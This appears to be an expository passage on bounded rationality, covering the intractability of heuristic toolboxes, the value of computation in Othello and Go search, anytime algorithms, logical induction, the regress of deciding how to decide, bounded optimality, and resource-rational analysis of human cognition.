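In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein agreed that people can trust quick, skilled judgment if the environment is regular enough to learn and the person making the judgment has had long practice with good feedback. Firefighting and chess generally meet these conditions, but picking stocks does not.

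### How hard it is to build the toolbox

A person needs many heuristics and a way to choose between them. Gigerenzer calls this collection the adaptive toolbox and holds that evolution and learning have fitted it to our surroundings. One argument for the toolbox is that each heuristic is easy to carry out, whereas maximizing expected utility can take an impossible amount of computation.

Finding the right toolbox of heuristics, however, may take as much computation as deliberating. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, and Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) extended the proof in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*. In their model, an environment is a list of situations, each with certain events present and certain actions that are satisfactory. A heuristic is a short list of questions about events, each of which may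 lead to an action, and another such list selects which heuristic to use. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that picks a satisfactory action in at least a given share of situations.

With 40 possible events and 10 actions, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ toolboxes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. That alone doesn't make the task intractable, because a clever method might skip most of them. Rich and colleagues therefore prove that the task is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Computer scientists widely believe that no such methods exist.

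The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard. Given a network of people, can you choose a group of at most k so that everyone else knows someone in it? The proof turns any network into an environment that has a good enough toolbox exactly when such a group exists. A fast way of finding toolboxes would therefore solve the network problem too.

The task remains NP-hard even if a good toolbox is certain to exist, and even if there is only one heuristic to design. It is also NP-hard to repair a good toolbox after a single event, action or situation changes. A small change in the environment may require rearranging the whole toolbox, so a process that makes one small improvement at a time can get stuck.

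The most promising reply is that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Evolved rules only had to work in the environments our ancestors lived in, not in every possible one. Some cases are easy. If there are two actions and exactly one is satisfactory in each situation, always taking the one that works more often succeeds at least half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less trivial example, in which some order of cues would let take-the-best answer every known case correctly. The greedy method is then guaranteed to find such an order.

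Rich and colleagues accept that real environments may be easier, but argue that defenders of the toolbox must then identify what makes them easier. Pointing to heuristics that work is not enough, because researchers choose both the heuristic and the task. Appealing to luck is not enough either. Luck could explain a coin landing tails 100 times in a row, but anyone would first check whether the coin was fair.

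The proof removes an advantage that the toolbox seemed to have over its rivals. It doesn't show that people lack good heuristics, or that any particular heuristic is hard to use. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) find the same difficulty in resource-rational analysis, which treats the mind as making the best use of limited computation. Both theories make thinking easy by assuming that evolution has already done the hard computation.

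## Deciding how long to think

With a rule such as take-the-best, the search stops at the first cue that separates the two cities. An agent facing an unfamiliar problem has no such rule and must judge whether more thought is worth the time. In 1971 the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard for this judgment, which Russell and Subramanian quote. He distinguished Type I rationality, which means maximizing expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort, from Type II rationality, which is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A player in the primality game who takes the dollar instead of testing a thirty-digit number is rational in the Type II sense.

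Good's main example was chess. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when Good suggested using it to control a chess program's search and J. E. Matheson independently proposed choosing computations by their economic value.

### The value of a computation

In the late 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a way to measure what a single piece of thinking is worth. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the chosen action, minus the cost of the time the computation takes:

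VOC(c) = E[max m′(a)] − max m(a) − cost(c).

Here m(a) is the agent's current estimate of the value of action a, m′(a) is its estimate after running computation c, and each maximum is over all available actions. E is the average over the possible results of c.

Suppose a player estimates that move A is worth 10 and move B is worth 9. A computation would reveal B to be worth 14 with probability 0.2 and 7.75 otherwise. If it reveals 14, the player switches to B and gains 4. If it reveals 7.75, the player keeps to A and gains nothing. Before subtracting the cost of time, the computation is therefore worth

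0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 10 − 10 = 0.8.

If the delay reduces the payoff by 0.3, the computation has a net value of 0.5 and the player should run it. If the delay reduces the payoff by 1.0, the net value is −0.2 and the player should play A immediately.

The estimate of 9 for B already accounts for both possibilities, since 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 7.75 = 9. On average, the computation leaves that estimate unchanged. It has value only because the player can change moves after seeing the result.

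This is why the value of a computation differs from the amount of information it provides. Another computation might put B at 9.9 or 8.1 with equal probability. By the usual measure, it would provide more information than the first (1 bit against 0.72), but it wouldn't help a player who has to move immediately afterwards, because A would still be the better move in both cases. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that a program that always picks the most informative computation can get an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. The two measures coincide for one kind of task, in which the agent states probabilities and a logarithmic formula scores them.

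Ranking computations by value per unit of cost can also mislead. A computation worth 0.1 that costs 0.01 has a much higher ratio than one worth 0.8 that costs 0.3. But if the player has time for only one, the second is better, because its net value is 0.5, compared with 0.09 for the first.

### One computation at a time

The formula above assumes that the player will act as soon as the computation ends. But the result may make another computation worth running, and the full value of the first includes this possibility. Tuisov gives equations for the full value, but solving them is generally as hard as the original problem. Russell and Subramanian object to type II rationality for the same reason, since finding the best sequence of computations for a decision is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the decision.

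Most programs therefore use an approximation called the myopic or single-step rule. They estimate the net value of each available computation as if they would act immediately after it, run the one with the highest net value, and repeat. When no computation has a positive net value, they act.

According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the rule is optimal when each computation improves the choice by less than the one before. It fails when computations are useful only in combination. Suppose two computations are available, each equally likely to raise or lower B's estimate by 0.9, and running either one reduces the player's payoff by 0.05. Either computation alone can only move B to 9.9 or 8.1, which doesn't change the choice. Under the single-step rule, each therefore has a net value of −0.05, and the player chooses A without running either. A better plan is to run the first computation,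 and then run the second only if the first raised B's estimate. A quarter of the time both raise it, B is worth 10.8, and the player gains 0.8. The average gain is 0.2, from which the computations subtract an average of 0.075.

Programs that choose moves by simulating many random games learn very little from any one game. In *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012), David Tolpin and Solomon Eyal Shimony report that the single-step value of one more simulation is often zero, because a single game can't change which move looks best.

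Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the single-step rule calls for another computation, so does the best possible policy. The rule can therefore make an agent think too little but never too much. To reduce this error, they propose a "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same action. In the example, it would find the plan of examining B twice. It works only if each computation affects the estimate of just one action, which is often untrue in planning, where two plans may share many steps. In simulated choices among 25 actions, the blinkered rule did better than every alternative they tested, including the single-step rule.

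Even the best policy sometimes deliberates longer than a decision is worth. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an action that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds. The agent can simulate the second action as often as it likes. Simulated successes and failures cancel one for one, so only the difference between their totals matters.

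If a success is worth 1 and each simulation costs 0.005, the best policy is to continue until successes or failures are ahead by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average. But whenever the totals are level, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be level again two simulations later, so there is no limit to how long the process can last. Knowing the second action's success rate exactly would be worth only 1/12, or about 0.083. In about one run in 660, the simulations cost more than that. The policy is still the best one, because past costs can't be recovered and an agent whose totals are level is in the same position as at the start, when simulating was worthwhile.

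### Tests in Othello and Go

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald applied the single-step rule to Othello. Their program played against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips only the lines of play that cannot affect its choice. Both programs evaluated positions the same way and differed only in which positions they examined. Russell and Wefald's program won easily and examined far fewer positions, although they called the single-step assumption "untenable in general".

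Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper written around 1990, describes an improved version. It could examine the replies to a move one at a time and stop when the next was unlikely to matter. These were its results:

| Alpha-beta's search depth | Wins, selective program | Wins, alpha-beta | Positions, selective program | Positions, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
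| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

The selective program examined about one-sixtieth as many positions as the deeper search it played against. Eight games are too few to show that it was the stronger player, since a player evenly matched with its opponent would win at least six of eight about one time in seven. The results are better evidence that it could play about as well with far less search. Search was measured in positions examined, which excludes the time the program spent deciding what to examine.

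Hay and colleagues ran a larger test in Go, on a small 9×9 board. Their program played against UCT, a popular method for choosing which moves to simulate. UCT comes from the theory of slot machines, in which a gambler wants to find the best machine without losing much money on the others, so it tends to avoid simulating moves that look bad. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so they chose simulations by how likely they were to change the final decision. They applied this rule only to the move the program was about to make, and used UCT for later positions.

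Each comparison had 1,000 games. With 10,000 simulations per move, the new method won 64% of them, far more than chance could explain. It also stopped early when further simulation had little value, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. This helped most with intermediate amounts of computation. With fewer simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with more, the saved simulations added little. Even with the theory, the researchers had to find a suitable stopping threshold by trial and error.

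### Anytime algorithms

The single-step rule chooses between small computations. Another approach treats a whole procedure as a unit and decides how long to run it. This works best with an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988. A chess program can work this way by searching one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeping the best move from the last completed search.

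A performance profile is a curve that gives the quality of a procedure's answer for each amount of running time. A designer can estimate it by running the procedure on many sample problems. Suppose the average quality is 5 after one second, and each further second halves the remaining distance to a perfect score of 10. The best time to stop depends on the cost of delay:

| Seconds | Average quality | Net value if a second costs 1 | Net value if a second costs 2 |
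|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 5.50 | **3.50** |
| 3 | 8.75 | **5.75** | 2.75 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 5.38 | 1.38 |

The agent should stop after three seconds if each second of delay loses it 1 unit of value, and after two if each loses it 2. Because this curve flattens steadily, the agent can decide when to stop by checking only whether the next second will gain more than it loses. If the curve stayed flat for a while and then jumped, an agent using this method would stop too early, as it does under the single-step rule.

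A profile describes an average problem, and the one at hand may be easier or harder. If a chess program's preferred move has stayed the same through several searches, each deeper than the last, it may be reasonable to stop earlier than the profile indicates.

### Making a procedure interruptible

Some procedures, called contract algorithms, must be given a time budget in advance. Their work is organized around that budget, and they may have no useful answer if interrupted early. In 1991 Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to make any contract algorithm interruptible. Their method runs the algorithm with a budget of 1 second, then restarts it with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. When interrupted, it returns the answer from the last run that finished.

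The loss from not knowing the deadline is at most a factor of four. Suppose the interruption comes at time t, after at least one run has finished, and the last finished run had a budget of 2ᵏ seconds. The next run, with a budget of 2ᵏ⁺¹, has not finished. So t must be less than the total time for all the runs up to and including that one:

t < 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁺¹ = 2ᵏ⁺² − 1 < 4 × 2ᵏ.

Dividing by 4 gives 2ᵏ > t/4, so the last finished run had more than a quarter of the total time. If longer budgets never make answers worse, an agent that waits 4T seconds gets an answer at least as good as the original procedure would have given with a budget of T seconds.

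The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. The 16-second run finishes at second 31, so an interruption just before then leaves only the answer from the 8-second run. An interruption just after would leave the answer from the 16-second run, which took more than half the total time.

Doubling is the best fixed multiplier. If each budget is r times the one before, the same reasoning gives a factor of r²/(r − 1), which has its minimum of 4 when r is 2 and is 4.5 when r is 1.5 or 3. In 1999 Zilberstein and colleagues proved that no sequence of budgets can achieve a factor below four on a single processor. Several processors working in parallel can do better.

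### Probabilities for facts one could deduce

In the first example, the player thought there was a 0.2 probability that B would turn out to be worth 14. If the game is chess and the computation is a search with fixed rules for scoring positions, the result follows from facts the player already has. Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so the player must give a value of 14 a probability of either 1 or 0.

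This would make the computation worthless, because the player would learn nothing from it. If the probability is 1, B's estimate is already 14 and the player will choose B without computing anything. If it is 0, the estimate is already 7.75 and the player will choose A. Any computation that uses only information the agent already has would be worthless for the same reason, so the theory needs to allow logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that the agent could in principle deduce.

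The usual argument for the strict requirement involves betting. Suppose B is worth 7.75. A player who gives a probability of 0.2 to B being worth 14 would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is, and such a ticket cannot win. But to recognize the bet as bad, the player would have to run the computation whose value is in question.

In practice, programmers use past results to estimate how much further search will help. Russell's Othello program relied on statistics about how far searching deeper had changed the estimates of earlier positions. A probability of 0.2 that a search will raise the estimate by a given amount could likewise mean that one in five searches of similar positions had done so.

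The impossible possible worlds that Halpern and colleagues use provide a more general answer. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) shows that under weak conditions one can infer from an agent's preferences which worlds, possible or not, it considers. On this approach, thinking means ruling out impossible worlds one by one. Such an agent may also respond to how a problem is presented. In a game with a list of 45,000 strategies, a player will probably notice if the second is always better than the first, but may well choose the first if the better strategy is 20,000th on the list.

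Allowing such probabilities leaves open which ones are reasonable. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a method called logical induction, which works like a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and its price is the claim's probability. A separate program slowly proves theorems. The method sets prices so that no trader with a fast strategy (one that runs in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

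Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the price of each claim settles towards a limit, and the limits obey the laws of probability. They also proved that the price of every provable claim approaches 1. If a fast program can list a series of provable claims, the market eventually prices each one close to 1 by the time it is listed, even if its proof takes much longer to find. If no fast strategy can find a pattern in a series of remote digits of π, the price of a claim that the next digit is a 7 approaches 10%, which is the kind of estimate Savage's gambler would want.

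These guarantees apply only in the long run. The market would still satisfy the condition if its first million days of prices were nonsense, because a trader could make only a limited profit from those days. No general method can calculate how long a price will take to get close to its limit. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. A chess player who must move within three minutes therefore has no guarantee that 0.2 is a sensible estimate.

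### The regress

Type II rationality faces an objection that came up earlier with Simon's house seller. Deciding how long to think is itself a decision, and it also takes thought. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, uses the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They could simply pick an amount, or first choose a method for working it out. They could also think about how to choose a method, and so on. The argument runs as follows:

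1. Thinking has costs, so a limited agent should choose a way of deciding that is worth its cost.
2. Choosing a way of deciding is itself a decision.
3. To make any decision rationally, an agent must first make a rational choice about how to decide.
4. A rational action therefore requires an endless series of earlier decisions.
5. A limited agent can't complete an endless series of decisions.
6. No limited agent can therefore act rationally.

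The conclusion is hard to accept, because people do stop thinking and act, often sensibly. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, the philosopher Hanti Lin takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop.

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) addresses a version of the problem in economic models. Some economists explain imperfect choices by assuming that agents use the best decision procedure, given the time and effort thinking takes. But agents who can't choose perfectly between actions may not be able to choose perfectly between procedures either.

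In Lipman's example, an agent chooses between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. An agent who doesn't know whether the number is prime could try to compute the answer, which adds options. The agent may not know whether a calculator can handle the computation, and could buy a book of algorithms to find out. A complete model has to include every such doubt and every way of resolving it.

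Lipman proves that the process of adding doubts and options eventually reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already contains every available way of resolving the agent's doubts about those options. The agent then picks whichever option seems best, such as taking the money or studying algorithms. Economists can therefore consistently assume that agents choose the best procedure, as long as "best" means best in the agent's own view.

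These levels are steps in the economist's construction of the model, so the agent doesn't have to work through them all. Even an infinite series of levels, one for each whole number, may not be enough. A procedure could examine one doubt from each level in turn, starting at level 0, and because it would draw on every level, it would belong to none of them. Lipman therefore extends the series beyond the whole numbers, using transfinite numbers. The proof also requires a limit on how much a single computation can reveal, because otherwise there would always be more possible computations than the model's list of doubts could cover.

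This answers the charge of inconsistency but gives an agent little help in deciding when to stop, because the proof shows that a fixed point exists but not how to find it. It also takes as given the agent's view of its options, which may be badly mistaken. An agent who wrongly believes that a calculator can test the number in a second still counts as choosing the best option. Thorstad adds that an endless hierarchy of this kind has little in common with the problems limited agents face.

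Thorstad discusses two other replies. The philosopher Philippe Mongin looked for cases in which thinking at any higher level would lead to the same action, so that the agent could skip those levels. But he found that this requires a procedure that recommends the same action whatever the facts are, and so ignores evidence. Jon Elster suggested that the agent should stop at some level and satisfice. Thorstad objects that a satisficer still needs an aspiration level, a rule for adjusting it and an order of search, and that people often deliberate about all three.

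Thorstad himself rejects the premise that every rational decision needs an earlier rational decision about how to make it. On this view, an action is rational if no alternative has higher expected utility, and a way of deciding is rational if no other way has higher expected utility once we count the time and effort of thinking. The agent need not have thought about how to decide. At high levels of deliberation about how to deliberate, the best policy is usually not to think at all, because deliberation at, in Thorstad's example, the twelfth order would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth doing.

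An awkward consequence of this view is that someone can decide rationally and still act irrationally. Thorstad imagines a traveler who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, lies within five miles of a conference, and meets a few other standards. This may be a sensible method, but it could lead the traveler to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. Simon would call the booking procedurally rational, whereas Thorstad calls the method rational and the booking irrational. Thorstad's description seems right, since a traveler who learned about the better room would probably want to change the booking, but not necessarily the method.

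The stakes also tend to shrink at higher levels. Suppose the player with moves A and B thinks the computation is equally likely to reduce the payoff by 0.3 or 1.0. Running it without checking which gains 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15 on average. Finding out the reduction first, and computing only if it is 0.3, would gain 0.5 half the time, or 0.25 on average. Checking is therefore worth at most 0.10, compared with 0.8 for the computation itself. If checking would reduce the payoff by more than 0.10, the player should skip it. The stakes may not always fall like this, and the player needs rough estimates to see that they do. But an agent can follow a good stopping rule without calculating any of this, if experience or a designer has supplied the rule. Russell and Subramanian ask which program a designer should install.

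## Bounded optimality: the best program for a limited machine

An agent with Type II rationality thinks in the best possible way before each decision. Russell and Subramanian ask instead which program, installed once, would serve a given machine best over all the decisions it will face. They call an agent that runs this program bounded-optimal. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz had used the term in 1987. His list of papers on the subject, *Bounded optimality*, includes a 1988 analysis of decisions under urgency and deadlines.

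The argument for bounded optimality is that a designer controls only the program. The program produces the agent's actions and computations, so a theory that demands the best actions or computations may demand something no program can deliver. Type II rationality has this fault because it demands the best computations, and choosing them takes time. A bounded-optimal chess player may sometimes examine the wrong positions, as long as no other program for the same machine would do better on average.

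### Agents, programs and feasibility

An agent function specifies what an agent does at each tick of the clock, given everything it has perceived so far. It describes only behavior. A machine runs a program one tick at a time. On each tick it takes in the latest input from its sensors, carries out a limited number of instructions, updates its memory and produces an action. A program l running on a machine M therefore produces one agent function, Agent(l, M). An agent function f is feasible for M if some program produces it:

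Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run}.

Feasibility is stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but feasible only if a program gives that output on time. The best move in chess is computable, but making it on the first tick is not feasible on any ordinary computer.

A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions, feasible or not, while a bounded-optimal agent has the best of the feasible ones. Let U(l, M, E) be the utility of what happens when M runs program l in environment E, and let p(E) be the probability of that environment. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest average utility:

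l_opt = argmax V(l, M), where V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × U(l, M, E).

The maximum is over all programs that M can run, and the sum is over all environments. The designer supplies the utilities and the program need not calculate them, so a list of fixed reactions could be bounded-optimal.

A best program always exists, because a machine with limited memory can hold only a finite number of programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs is about 2 to the power of 67 million, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them would get the best average results in tournament chess against human grandmasters. Nobody knows which one, so Russell and Subramanian prove their results for much simpler machines.

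### Three kinds of time pressure

Their simple agent makes a series of separate decisions in a real-time environment, where the value of an action depends on when the agent takes it. The agent has a set of rules, each with a running time t and a quality q, the expected payoff from acting on the rule's answer without delay. Its program is a list of rules to run in order. When time runs out or the list ends, the agent acts on the answer from the finished rule with the highest q.

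With a known deadline, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality among those that can finish in time. If each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a constant c, as when a taxi is waiting with its meter running, the best program is the single rule with the highest value of q − ct, where q is the rule's quality and t is its running time in seconds. If the deadline is uncertain but a signal marks its arrival, the best program may be a series of rules that starts with a quick one in case time is short.

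Russell and Subramanian give an example with three rules. Their qualities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and they take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. An agent that runs all three in order has an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7 seconds. The 0.7 rule would not finish until 14 seconds, which is always too late. There is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and a 30% chance that it falls later, so this program is worth

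0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The table compares it with each rule alone, and with the values if the agent knew that the deadline was at 8 seconds:

| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Value, deadline at 8 seconds | Value, deadline from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 rule | 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 rule | 5 | 0.50 | **0.25** |
| 0.7 rule | 7 | **0.70** | 0.21 |
| All three in order | 2, 7, 14 | 0.50 | **0.25** |

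With a known deadline of 8 seconds, the agent should run the 0.7 rule. With the uncertain deadline, that rule meets the deadline only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and it is no longer the best program even though it gives the best answers.

The example doesn't show that a series of rules can beat every single rule, because the 0.5 rule alone also scores 0.25. They tie because each rule has a quality of 0.1 per second of running time. When the deadline is spread evenly, as it is here, and there is time for both rules to finish, running a quick rule before a slower one helps only if the quick rule has the higher quality per second. If the 2-second rule had a quality of 0.4, running it before the 0.5 rule would score 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, compared with 0.32 for the best single rule.

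These results also depend on the agent getting a signal that time is about to run out. Russell and Subramanian mention but leave aside cases without one, such as researchers who must decide whether to publish a paper now or improve it and risk having someone else publish first. In the original example, an agent without this signal gets nothing if the deadline arrives before it has acted. Running the 0.2 rule and then the 0.5 rule before acting would be worth only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the agent should run the 0.5 rule alone.

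### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated machine that reads zip codes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine must deal with each letter before the next one arrives, and the arrival time is uncertain. It detects the next letter in time to act, then uses its best answer so far or, if that isn't good enough, sends the current letter to a reject bin. They wanted to know whether a series of neural networks would do better than the single network used in a real sorting system of the period.

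They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a proportion 1 − e^(−0.9t) of zip codes correctly, which is 59% after one second, 83% after two and 99% after five. The program could use any of 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. The best series and the best single network both performed best when letters arrived every 10 seconds on average. At that rate, the series did about 7% better on the same hardware because it ran a quick network first, so it had an answer ready more often and rejected fewer letters. Its lead grew as arrival times became more variable. The size of the gain depends on the assumed accuracy curve, which favors quick networks because it rises steeply at first and then flattens.

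Finding the best series was easy. Running a worse rule after a better one only causes delay, so the designer needs to consider only series in which each rule is better than the last. With 40 networks, this leaves about a trillion series, but dynamic programming, a standard method that builds the best long series from the best shorter ones, finds the best one in roughly a million steps.

### Allowing for a faster machine

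Strict bounded optimality is a fragile property. A program loses it if a tiny change would save a fraction of a second. Computer scientists face a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and usually ignore constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian adapt this practice to define asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

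V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, and V* is a program's value in the worst environment of complexity n. The program may need a faster machine to match its rivals, but the extra speed it needs doesn't keep growing as problems get harder. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because a real-time environment keeps changing while the program computes.

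Russell and Subramanian use the doubling construction to build universal programs, which have this property whatever the time pressure. With the three rules, such a program runs the rule that is best for a 1-second deadline, then the ones that are best for 2, 4 and 8 seconds. No rule can finish in 1 second, so the program runs the 0.2 rule twice and then the 0.7 rule. On a machine four times as fast, its answer is always at least as good as the best program's answer on the original machine. On the original machine, with the deadline between 0 and 10 seconds, it is worth only 0.16 instead of 0.25. If time has a constant cost, the program also needs to be told how good an answer must be before it stops, which is an aspiration level like Simon's.

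### Which problems should the designer expect?

Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, supports bounded optimality as a goal for designing agents. However, one of the two difficulties Das sees with it is that a program can be optimal only for an expected set of problems, and it isn't obvious how to choose that set.

If a designer expects deadlines between 0 and 10 seconds, running all three rules in order and running the 0.5 rule alone are both bounded-optimal, but the series copes better when that expectation is wrong. If the deadlines turn out to fall between 0 and 4 seconds, the series earns 0.10, while the 0.5 rule never finishes and earns nothing. If they fall between 0 and 20 seconds, the series earns 0.435 and the 0.5 rule earns 0.375.

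Russell and Subramanian show that if an agent learns about its problems from experience, small errors in learning lead to small losses. Suppose each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within 0.01 of the truth. The resulting program falls short of the best one by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. This result assumes that the designer knows the distribution of deadlines and that the environment stays the same during learning.

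Das argues that the same problem arises in learning. He imagines an agent called Mary who must make 100 yes-or-no predictions, learning after each one whether it was right. Under standard theory, she would start with probabilities and update them after every answer, but full updating usually takes too much computation. None of the many practical learning methods is best for every kind of data, so Mary's designer needs to know what sort of data she will see in order to choose one. Das recommends testing programs on problems as realistic as possible.

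The set of problems also includes everything else the agent has to do. A machine that holds conversations, buys plane tickets and orders food must divide its computing power among these tasks. As Das points out, the best program overall might not be the best for any one of them.

Like any theory based on expected utility, bounded optimality has to get its probabilities from somewhere. This is a limitation because a proof that a program is optimal holds only for the stated distribution.

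### Who finds the best program?

Das also points out that finding the best program is usually intractable, so under bounded optimality the designer, rather than the agent, faces an impossible calculation.

Das replies that the designer has to optimize only once, whereas an agent that optimized its own thinking would have to start again with every decision. A mail sorter that handles six letters a minute processes over three million a year. If its designer used a week of computing time to find the best series of networks, that would add less than a fifth of a second per letter over the first year.

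This reply works when the search is long but possible. Searching through all the programs that fit in 8 megabytes would take too long to be worthwhile, however often the result was used, unless nearly all of them could be skipped. The mail sorter avoids the problem because its machine can only run lists of ready-made networks, and the best list is easy to find. But a program of some other kind on a more flexible machine might do better. Rich and colleagues proved that using evolution to do the search doesn't remove the difficulty either.

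The definition is still useful for comparing programs, even if nobody can find the best one. If one chess program scores better than another on the same computer against the same opponents, it is closer to bounded optimality. Das therefore suggests that economists who want realistic agents in their models should use the best program known for the agents' problems. This standard is workable, but it changes whenever someone writes a better program.

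### The mind as a limited machine

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. In resource-rational analysis, the brain is the machine, and the researcher asks which mental strategy would make the best use of its limited time and computing power. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) set out an early version, and Lieder (2020) describes drawing on Russell and Subramanian's framework to make the theory mathematically precise. The fullest account is by Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*. Their resource-rational strategy h* is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the expected cost of thinking:

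h* = argmax (E[utility of the result] − E[cost of thinking]),

where the maximum is over all strategies that the brain can carry out. This resembles Stigler's account of search costs, but Lieder and Griffiths don't suppose that people solve the equation. They think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good strategies, which people then simply use. They also expect the match with the ideal to be imperfect.

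The analysis has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that a mental ability solves.
2. Assume a set of mental operations and a cost for each.
3. Work out the strategy that best balances accuracy against cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they don't match, revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

In one test of planning, Frederick Callaway, Lieder and colleagues asked people to plan routes on a computer that hid the gain or loss at each location until they clicked on it, so the clicks recorded how people planned. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took. But only about 55% of their individual planning steps matched those of the best strategy. Good results are therefore weak evidence that someone is using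 the best strategy, because quite different ways of planning can score almost as well.

In a stronger test, a computer program first worked out the best strategy for choosing between bets whose payoffs were hidden until someone clicked on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the others, the best strategy was one that nobody had described before. It combines take-the-best with satisficing, so a person using it checks what each bet pays for the likeliest outcome and takes the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment found that people do use this strategy, as predicted, specifically in the kind of problem where it works best.

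Evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) uses a chess engine to estimate how much players stood to gain from further thought in a large set of online games. Players thought longer about moves where they had more to gain from it, and their timing also reflected the disadvantage of using up the clock.

### Can a suitable cost explain anything?

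In commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, several researchers complained that the method gives its users too much freedom. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev argued that for most laboratory tasks it is not hard to find assumptions that make people's behavior look nearly rational. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus added that the brain's structure constrains everything it does, so the claim that it does its best within its constraints could become meaningless.

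In the earlier example, the answer's quality was 5 after one second, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three, and it kept rising towards 10. If each second subtracts a fixed penalty from that quality, stopping after one second is best when the penalty is between 2.5 and 5, after two when it is between 1.25 and 2.5, and after three when it is between 0.625 and 1.25. A researcher who chooses the penalty after seeing when someone stopped can call any of these decisions optimal.

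The choice of mental operations gives similar freedom. It can even justify guessing X about 70% of the time instead of always, as people did in Simon's example. Edward Vul and colleagues calculated in 2014 that it can be best to imagine a single outcome and act on it, provided that acting takes no more than about three times as long as imagining an outcome. People who did this would produce the 70% pattern. The model correctly predicts that people will choose the likelier option more often when the stakes rise. But it assumes that people must imagine outcomes to choose. Someone who had noticed that X was more common could guess X every time without imagining anything.

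Bounded optimality in its original form is less open to this complaint. The cognitive scientists Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes pointed out in their commentary that it doesn't need a separate penalty for thinking. A slow mail sorter loses utility because the next letter arrives, and anyone can measure the time between letters. Resource-rational analysis can include a penalty for mental effort, which is much harder to measure.

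Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers should base costs on independent measurements, such as how fast people can carry out a mental operation. If researchers have to estimate a cost from behavior, they should judge the model by its predictions about other behavior. Suppose someone stops after two seconds in the example above, which implies a cost between 1.25 and 2.5 per second. If a second task pays four times as much for the same quality, the model predicts that they will stop after exactly four seconds for any cost in this range. If they stop after two again, the model is wrong or the cost differs between the tasks. Lieder and Griffiths concede that mental costs are still hard to measure, which can make their models hard to refute in practice. They also describe resource rationality as a tool for finding out how the mind works, and say they never aimed to prove people rational.

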